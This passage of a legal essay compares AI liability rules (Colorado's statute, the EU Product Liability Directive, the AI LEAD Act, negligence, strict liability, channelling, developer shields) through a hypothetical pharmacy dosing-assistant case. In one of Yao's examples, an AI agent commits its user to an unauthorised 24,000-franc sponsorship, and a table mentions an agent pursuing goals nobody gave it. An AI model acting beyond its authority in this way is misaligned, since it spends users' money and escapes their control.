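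### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Colorado has passed a law on how to divide fault between those two parties, but only for one kind of claim. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It applies to decisions made on or after that date.

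Under Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), courts must allocate fault among developers and deployers according to their relative fault in lawsuits for unlawful discrimination under state law. The claim must arise from a "consequential decision" that automated technology materially influenced, such as one about a job, a home, a loan, insurance or access to health care. The rule wouldn't help divide the loss in the pharmacy case, because a patient who receives an unsafe dose has a claim for negligence, not discrimination.

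The Colorado provision could apply to a dispute like the one over Workday's hiring software. Suppose a Colorado employer's screening tool unlawfully rejects an older applicant, who wins $50,000, and the court finds the tool's developer 60% at fault and the employer 40%. Their shares are $30,000 and $20,000. It is less clear whether the applicant could collect the full $50,000 from the employer, because that depends on other Colorado law. The provision's heading includes the words "no joint and several liability", but its text says only that the provision doesn't create such liability, "except to the extent permitted under existing law".

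Under this rule, the developer is liable only if the deployer used the technology in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. A developer whose manual describes only narrow uses can still be liable for wider uses that it advertised.

The law also stops the two companies from using a contract to undo the court's division of the loss. An indemnity is void if it would make one company pay for the other's part in the discrimination. The exception is for a developer whose customer used the technology in a way the developer never intended or promoted, provided the developer had given the customer the information the law requires, including the technology's known limitations. Both companies may still buy insurance. Under a rule like this, the developer in the pharmacy case couldn't use an indemnity to make the chain pay for the developer's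 silence about the dosing fault.

### Who should bear the missing share

Critics of joint and several liability often cite *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987). A woman was driving a small car on a ride at the Florida park when her fiancé rammed it from behind. The jury found her 14% at fault, her fiancé 85% and Disney 1%. The Florida Supreme Court upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86% of her damages.

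It seems unfair for a party with 1% of the fault to pay nearly everything, and a rule that allows it encourages people to sue whoever has the most money. An AI developer with millions of users could face a very large risk of having to pay for every careless user who is insolvent. The rule could also ruin a small deployer, such as a care home with 10% of the fault whose supplier cannot be made to pay.

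But the percentages compare the wrongdoers with one another and don't measure how much of the injury each one caused. In the pharmacy case, either company could have prevented the whole loss. Somebody has to bear the caregiver's missing $20,000, and the case for choosing the companies over the patient is that they were careless and the patient was not. That argument is much weaker for someone like the woman in the Disney case, whose own share of the fault was 14 times the company's.

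Several liability also encourages companies to leave error checking to people who can't pay for their mistakes. If a pharmacy chain leaves the final check for errors to customers with little money, it can expect a jury to assign them some of the fault, and nobody will pay that share. Under joint and several liability, the chain gains much less by doing this, and the developer has a reason to ask whether the companies it sells to are careful and insured.

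Oregon's version of reallocation is a sensible compromise. It doesn't increase the share of a defendant with 25% or less of the fault, or of one no more at fault than the injured person. A care home with 10% of the fault would pay only $10,000 of a $100,000 loss. The developer and the chain, at 40% each, would each pay $45,000, and the patient would recover everything.

The hardest case is when the patient can't sue the developer. It is harsh to make the chain pay the full $100,000 when it was only 40% at fault. But the chain, unlike the patient, could have insisted on a supplier that it could sue or that carried insurance.

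## Product liability and proposals for new liability rules

The rules for dividing a loss help the patient only after she has shown that somebody was careless, and the companies hold most of the evidence. Product liability removes part of that burden, because a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The European Union is extending this rule to AI, and American legislators and scholars have proposed several others. Four questions help to compare them:

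1. Does the rule name somebody who can't pass the patient's claim on?
2. Can that party prevent the harm and pay for it?
3. Do the other parties still have a reason to take care?
4. Does the rule work if the developer is abroad, is insolvent or has released open weights?

A company passes on a patient's claim when it can tell her to sue somebody else, but not when it pays her and then recovers the money from its supplier. A developer that releases open weights publishes the trained model, so anybody can run or alter it without the developer's help.

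### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 covers products first marketed after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports a correction. Models already on sale stay under the 1985 directive until a substantial update makes them new products. Developers update their models often, so many may soon come under the new directive.

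Lawyers used to argue about whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council's new directive, *liability for defective products* (2024), lists it as one, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. An AI developer therefore counts as a manufacturer.

Information still isn't a product, so companies can argue that bad advice from their software doesn't make it defective. In a 2021 case against the Austrian publisher Krone, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper isn't defective just because it prints bad health advice. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The pharmacy chain could make the same argument about its assistant's advice. But the chain offered the assistant as software for checking doses, and it fails at that function if it approves unsafe ones.

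The chain put its own name on the assistant, so it is the assistant's manufacturer. The developer made the model, which is a component of the assistant. If a defect in the model made the assistant defective, both companies are liable for the whole loss.

A firm can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, a substantial modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and must create a new danger or increase an existing one. Retraining a general chatbot to prescribe medicines might qualify. The firm can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it hadn't changed.

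### What counts as a defect, and who has to prove it

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe. Foreseeable use includes mistakes people make when they aren't concentrating, so the wrong weight and the skipped warning don't rule out the companies' liability. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm or a dose checker, failed to do so.

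It is less clear how often an AI system may be wrong before it is defective, because the directive doesn't give a number. Suppose a carefully built assistant wrongly approves one unsafe dose in 10,000 and a good pharmacist approves one in 1,000. A patient who receives an unsafe dose from the assistant can argue that she was entitled to a correct answer, and the company can reply that nobody is entitled to perfection. The pharmacy case is easier to judge because the developer had found a particular fault and left it in.

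The patient must still prove the defect, her loss and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to hand over its test results. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant doesn't disclose the relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, which can include a rule about keeping logs.
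- The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

The court must also presume causation if the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The European Parliament and Council specify that she doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

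### The remaining defences

A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the defect probably arose after it marketed the product, but this defence doesn't cover defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. It also isn't liable if obeying the law caused the defect. A manufacturer that designs a product to learn remains liable for harmful behaviour that it didn't expect, which largely rules out the excuse that the model acted by itself.

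The "development risk" defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. The pharmacy developer can't use this defence, because it discovered the fault, which shows that the fault was discoverable.

A component maker has a further defence if the problem lay in the design of the finished product. The developer could argue that the real defect was the lack of a pharmacist to check the assistant's answers. This would be a good argument if the model were sound, but the model itself confirmed unsafe doses.

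A third party's mistake, such as the caregiver's, doesn't reduce what either company owes the patient. Only her own fault, or that of somebody she is responsible for, can reduce her compensation. The companies can't limit their liability to her by contract either. In the pharmacy case, she could collect her medical costs and lost income in full from either company, while payment for pain and suffering depends on national law. The two companies would then settle their shares under national law and their contract. A manufacturer that uses a small software firm's component may agree not to claim the money back from that firm.

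If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, a firm that handles at least two of storage, packaging, addressing and dispatch may be liable, though this is little help when a model is delivered over the internet. The patient in the pharmacy case can more simply sue the pharmacy chain, because it is a manufacturer too. If every liable company is insolvent, member states are allowed, but not required, to set up a compensation scheme.

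The directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity. A pharmacy chain that builds such a model into its assistant is liable for the model's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. A company that gives weights away to attract customers is harder to classify. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an article for small businesses, thinks the commercial setting would matter more than the fact that the weights are free, but isn't certain.

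The directive also leaves out some common AI harms. It covers injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data, but not discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses. If the assistant had only charged the patient twice, she would have to claim under a different law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts a firm's strict liability when its branded agent injures someone with JPMorgan's decision to make the client bear losses caused by its AI agent.

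### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria had finished consulting on a draft, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

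Delay matters because a patient generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until her country implements the directive, she has to rely on existing national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. She might also sue the state for the delay, but that is a poor substitute for suing the pharmacy.

Countries may make their rules stricter or looser than the directive only where it allows this. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) still reports several differences. Finland's draft has no development risk defence, while most others keep it. Denmark would make distributors liable unless they prove they weren't at fault, and would count carelessness further up the supply chain against them, much like a nondelegable duty. The German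 and Slovak drafts leave out the special rule on small software firms. Germany's government thought ordinary contract law made it unnecessary.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which the product directive leaves to national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. These rules might have helped a rejected job applicant, or a patient who wanted to sue the pharmacy chain for removing its pharmacists rather than for selling a defective assistant.

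In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year. Critics thought the proposal overlapped with the AI Act and the new product rules. Axel Voss, who was leading the European Parliament's work on it, objected that withdrawal would leave companies facing different national laws. Both sides were partly right. The patient in the pharmacy case loses little from the withdrawal because her injury falls under the product directive, but people with financial losses or discrimination claims still have to rely on whatever help their national law provides.

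### The AI LEAD Act

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to settle the question for AI systems nationwide. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first.

Under the bill, a developer would be liable if it didn't take reasonable care in designing its system or warning about its dangers. It would also be liable for breaking an express promise about the system, or for selling one that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would stop developers from using their terms to waive people's rights or unreasonably limit liability. Foreign developers would need an agent in the United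 States to accept legal papers.

The pharmacy developer would probably lose because it released a model it knew had a fault. The chain's position is less certain because building an assistant on a model may not count as a substantial modification. If it doesn't, the patient would have to rely on ordinary negligence law against the chain. Negligence would be fairly easy to prove in this case, but harder if the chain had kept some safeguards.

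Opponents of a rule like this worry about developers who can't control how people use their models. A university group that publishes a small model can't employ lawyers and buy insurance as a large company can. A reasonable design is also hard to define for a system that people use for everything from poetry to medicine. The bill would let states add stronger protections, so companies wouldn't get a single national standard.

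Most of these objections fail in the pharmacy case because of what the developer knew, but a developer without that knowledge would have a fair complaint. The requirement for an agent lets the patient start a case against a foreign company, but she may still need a foreign court's help to collect any damages, and the requirement does not help her if the developer is bankrupt.

### Negligence with a malfunction rule

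Many scholars think negligence is a poor fit for AI because it is hard to prove what a careful developer would have done. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence for developers of general-purpose models, partly because it takes better account of benefits to people who don't pay for them.

Suppose an AI public-health assistant prevents 30 injuries a year and causes 10, each costing $100,000. The public is better off by $2 million a year. Suppose also that the assistant earns its developer $600,000 a year. Under strict liability, the developer would owe $1 million a year for the ten injuries and would withdraw the assistant. Under negligence, a careful developer would owe nothing and would keep offering it. A developer could sometimes raise the price instead of withdrawing the product, so this argument against strict liability is strongest when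 most of the benefit goes to people the developer can't charge.

Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. Courts already let some plaintiffs in product cases infer a defect from an accident that shouldn't happen, such as the steering failing on a new car. He would add a similar "malfunction doctrine" to negligence. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety that people could legitimately expect, the plaintiff could go to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. He would also extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional injuries, for example when an AI agent does something very similar to fraud.

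This doctrine would help the patient if she never found the developer's test results. A pharmacy assistant that approves a dangerous dose arguably falls well short of legitimate expectations, so a jury could hear her claim. The developer could reply that it had tested the model carefully, but it would then have to explain what those tests showed. The doctrine wouldn't change how the jury divides fault, so under several liability she would still lose the caregiver's unpaid $20,000.

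A developer might object that jurors will treat every malfunction as proof of carelessness, which would in effect impose strict liability. Judges could limit that risk by applying the doctrine only to clear failures, but they would have to decide what people may legitimately expect from a technology that keeps changing.

Ramakrishnan accepts that liability can discourage developers from looking for dangers and disclosing them, much as Reed and colleagues warned about regulation. He concludes that courts can't solve this and that governments need to have someone check developers' work before harm occurs. That conclusion seems right, and it applies to the other liability proposals too.

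### Strict liability and punitive damages for uninsurable risks

Some AI accidents could be so large that no company could pay for them. Gabriel Weil, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (forthcoming in 2027), proposes treating the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then be liable for harm from its characteristic dangers even if they had been careful.

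Strict liability alone doesn't solve the problem of very large accidents. Suppose a release has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the developer and its insurer could pay at most $10 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, but they expect to pay only

1/10,000 × $10 billion = $1 million.

The other $99 million of expected harm doesn't affect the developer's calculations. A severe enough disaster may also leave no court to hear a claim.

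Weil would make up the difference with punitive damages in smaller accidents that show the same danger. If the release is likely to cause ten such accidents, the developer would pay an extra $9.9 million for each. This would give the developer a financial reason to prevent the catastrophe. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

The calculation depends on numbers that nobody knows, since a jury can't observe a 1-in-10,000 chance and experts hired by each side might differ by a factor of a thousand. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malice, recklessness or similar misconduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An extra $9.9 million for a $100,000 injury is 99 times the compensation. Courts may consider potential as well as actual harm, but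 Weil's rule would probably need new legislation, and perhaps a different reading of the Constitution.

The proposal is still valuable because other liability rules do little about a disaster that would bankrupt everyone responsible for it. But a catastrophe may come without a small accident first, and a company with little money can ignore punitive damages as easily as ordinary ones. The proposal would therefore have to rely heavily on insurance.

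The proposal would probably change little for the pharmacy patient. If a court applied strict liability to dosing errors, she could recover from the developer without proving carelessness. She wouldn't automatically receive the extra damages, because a wrong dose is an ordinary failure and is weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. The developer might still owe punitive damages under existing law for knowingly leaving patients in danger.

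### Treating the companies as one enterprise

Patients often can't tell whether an error began with the software, the hospital or the doctor. In "Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems" (2021), Benny Chan proposed that courts treat physicians, hospitals and the makers of clinical AI as a single enterprise. The patient could bring a claim against all of them under one theory, and they would divide the liability among themselves afterwards. David Vladeck suggested a similar approach for driverless cars in 2014.

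In the pharmacy case, this would make the developer and the chain jointly liable for the full $100,000. The patient wouldn't have to show whether the harm came from the model, the absence of a pharmacist or the connection between the developer's and the chain's systems. The caregiver wouldn't be part of the enterprise unless she had a professional role in it.

American courts have applied the idea of a common enterprise mainly to companies that share owners, offices and money, often to hide a fraud. A software supplier and a pharmacy with a standard contract are much more separate. Chan can reply that the companies chose to combine their work and that the patient experiences it as a single service. This reply is persuasive when a supplier designs a diagnostic tool with a hospital, but less so when a developer builds a general-purpose model without knowing the hospital exists.

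Sharing a loss can also weaken each company's reason to prevent it. Suppose the developer could spend $50 on a precaution that would prevent an expected loss of $90. If three members of the enterprise split losses equally, the developer saves only $30, so it won't take the precaution. The companies can avoid this by dividing the final cost according to fault. They would then have to argue over who was at fault, which the rule spares the patient from doing, but they could do so after she had been paid.

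### Liability through concerted action

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) starts from rules about people who act together. Under § 876 of the *Second Restatement*, a person who helps another cause harm can be liable if the two share a common design, if the helper knowingly gives substantial assistance to the other's breach of duty, or if the helper gives substantial assistance while breaching a duty of its own.

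Much of Yao's framework relies on other doctrines, though. It borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who studies how people form plans and carry them out together. Yao doesn't think that AI systems really share plans with people, but argues that an agent can behave as if it did, and that the records of the interaction can show where its actions departed from what the user had authorised. The framework applies different rules to different kinds of interaction:

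| What happened | Legal comparison | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The user controlled the system step by step | An ordinary tool | Normal rules on defects and warnings |
| The user set a goal and the agent chose how to pursue it | An independent contractor | Developer or deployer liable for dangerous methods that it failed to restrict |
| The system gave advice and a person followed it | A professional relying on a consultant | Depends on whether the system made its uncertainty and sources clear |
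| The agent pursued a goal that nobody had given it | An employee who abandons the job for private purposes | Developer strictly liable for a design defect |

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, which he had not authorised. Yao would ask whether the company had included a spending limit or a request for confirmation, and whether the man had knowingly given the agent authority to make such commitments.

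Yao's framework is a good way to investigate an agent's mistakes because investigators look at what each person allowed at each step. But the legal comparisons don't justify everything Yao proposes. Someone injured by a careless independent contractor can sue the contractor, but nobody can sue an AI agent. Moving that liability to the developer is a new policy choice that needs its own justification. Yao also writes much more about developers and users than about how to divide fault between a developer and a deployer.

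The pharmacy caregiver was following the assistant's advice. Yao would put more responsibility on the company behind the assistant if it presented its answer with false certainty, and more on the caregiver if it clearly showed that its answer was uncertain and told her to check with a pharmacist. Section 876 itself might apply to the developer, which supplied the model while breaching its own duty to warn. Proving that the developer knowingly assisted the chain's carelessness would be harder if the developer didn't know that the pharmacists had gone.

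Logs are essential to the framework, and the company that controls them is often the one facing a claim. Yao would let courts draw inferences against a company with missing or inadequate records, or make it prove its case. That would help the patient establish liability, but not collect from an insolvent company. Yao accepts this limit and leaves strict liability, compulsory insurance or a compensation fund to fill the gap.

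### Channelling claims to one insured party

Nuclear law makes it much simpler to work out whom to sue. Under the main international conventions, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if a supplier caused it. Victims generally can't sue the supplier. The operator must carry insurance, and countries may cap what it owes. The EU's product directive leaves nuclear accidents to these conventions where they apply.

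The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 reaches a similar result by making the operator's insurance cover anyone who might be liable. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the operators of the other reactors have to contribute, which gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. The insurance and these contributions together provide about $16 billion.

Cristian Trout proposed a version for AI in "Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses" (2024). Under his proposal, developers of the most advanced models would have strict, exclusive and capped liability for catastrophic events, and would have to insure against it. In the two-developer game, a premium that rose with risk would make going fast more expensive before anybody was hurt. Insurers could also require inspections.

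Like early nuclear insurers, AI insurers would have little past data to work from. A cap on liability also means that somebody else, probably the victims or the public, bears the largest losses. An AI model has far more kinds of user than a reactor. Exclusive liability makes sense when one operator controls the dangerous activity, but a model's dangers depend heavily on what deployers do with it.

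If the law channelled all claims in the pharmacy case to the developer, the developer's insurer would pay the patient $100,000, and the pharmacy chain would pay nothing for removing its pharmacists. Other pharmacies might then remove theirs too.

Britain's rules for self-driving cars avoid this problem. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays the injured person first and can then claim against whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. Under a similar rule for pharmacies, the chain's insurer would pay the patient and pursue the developer for its share. The insurer could charge more to a chain without pharmacists, or refuse to cover it. The patient would still be paid if the developer was abroad or had given its model away, although the insurer might then be unable to recover its money. This approach seems the most promising form of channelling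 for ordinary injuries, provided small deployers can afford the insurance.

### Protecting developers who meet conditions

Other proposals would limit developers' liability if they meet certain conditions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer from civil claims when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its system to serve a client. The developer would have to publish information about the model's design, tell professionals about its known limits and failures, and update this information promptly. It would lose protection for reckless or deliberate misconduct. This bill, too, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

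The bill has a sensible aim. If developers gain protection by disclosing, they have less reason to hide their test results, which is the problem Ramakrishnan identifies. A trained professional who knows about a fault may also be the best person to guard against it.

A developer could disclose a known fault instead of fixing it and let the doctor bear the consequences. The doctor might have no practical way to catch the error, and would then become what Elish called a moral crumple zone. A better liability shield would apply only if the professional could realistically use the information and the developer couldn't have fixed the fault at reasonable cost.

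The pharmacy developer wouldn't qualify if it hadn't published its tests. Publishing them wouldn't have been enough either, because the bill protects developers whose systems professionals use, and the pharmacy chain had removed its professionals. If a pharmacist had approved the dose after a full warning, the developer might be protected, and the patient would have to recover from the pharmacist or the chain. She would receive the full $100,000 only if they owed the developer's share as well as their own.

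States have considered other conditions. The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 offered a defence in injury cases to developers certified by state-approved private bodies. Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in 2026, proposed to protect developers of the most advanced models from claims over very large disasters if they had published safety reports and hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly. Certification could be a fair basis for a defence if the certifier is independent and strict. Publishing a report is a much weaker condition, and protecting developers from claims over the largest disasters removes liability where Weil thinks they already have too little.

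### The case for contract and against wider liability

Companies often know more about their own risks than legislators do. A hospital that employs engineers may prefer to buy a cheap model and test it in-house, while a small clinic may pay more for a supplier that accepts the risk. Contracts let each choose, and they work well when the loss falls on a business that understood the terms, as when a faulty agent deletes a company's own sales records.

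Wider liability also adds insurance and legal costs on top of compensation, and companies eventually pass these on to customers. A developer with ten million customers can cover a $100,000 loss by charging each of them a cent, while a care home with 20 residents would have to charge each of them $5,000. If every deployer is strictly liable, the care home may stop using a helpful tool or buy only from the largest supplier, whose promise to cover its losses is more reliable. Liability could then reduce competition without making residents safer.

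Open releases raise a similar problem, because a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them, repair every copy or find out who is using them. It may also have no sales revenue to pay for insurance. Strict liability for everything strangers do with the model could stop developers from publishing models, and researchers and small firms would then lose access to systems they can examine and adapt.

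These are strong reasons to limit strict liability for small deployers and noncommercial releases, and to let businesses allocate losses among themselves, but not to leave the patient without a claim. She never negotiated a price for the risk, and she gets no money from a contract between two companies if both can deny liability. Giving a model away also doesn't excuse a developer for hiding a fault it has found, since it could have published its test results with the weights.

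The EU's approach addresses much of this blame-shifting by making the commercial firm that builds the final product liable to the injured person. This is still hard on small firms, which can't limit their liability to that person and may have trouble recovering the money from a large supplier. Compulsory insurance with shared pools might make the burden manageable, but if insurers won't offer affordable cover, lawmakers will have to choose between setting up a public scheme and accepting fewer AI services.

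The table applies the four questions to each rule. The last row assumes that existing negligence law stays in place and that companies otherwise rely on their contracts.

| Rule | Who can't pass the patient's claim on? | Can they prevent the harm and pay? | Do others still have a reason to take care? | Does it work if the developer is abroad, insolvent or has released open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
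| EU directive | Both companies, if the model was defective | Usually, though a small deployer may struggle to do either | Yes, if the companies can recover from each other | Mostly, because the deployer remains liable |
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, and a deployer that substantially modifies or misuses the system | Usually | Partly, because other deployers depend on state law | Partly, because a US agent helps only against foreign developers |
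| Ramakrishnan's negligence rule | Any party that a jury finds careless | They can prevent it, but may be unable to pay | Yes | Only if another careless party can pay |
| Weil's strict liability | The developer | Yes for smaller harms, with insurance for larger ones | Yes, if deployers stay liable for carelessness | Only with compulsory insurance, which is difficult for open weights |
| Common enterprise | Every company in the enterprise | Together, usually | Yes, if final shares follow fault | Yes, if one member can be sued and can pay |
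| Yao's framework | Depends on what the logs show | Often, but it doesn't guarantee payment | Yes | No, except where a solvent deployer is also liable |
| Channelling to one insured party | The insured party | It can pay up to its cover, but may not control the danger | Only if its insurer can recover from others | Yes, if the insured party is local |
| Developer shield | The professional or deployer | Not always, because they may be unable to catch the fault | Developers have more reason to disclose faults but less to repair them | Only if the professional or deployer can pay |
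| Contract with existing negligence law | Any party she can prove careless | Depends on their control and assets | Yes, but indemnities can weaken it | Only if another careless party can pay |
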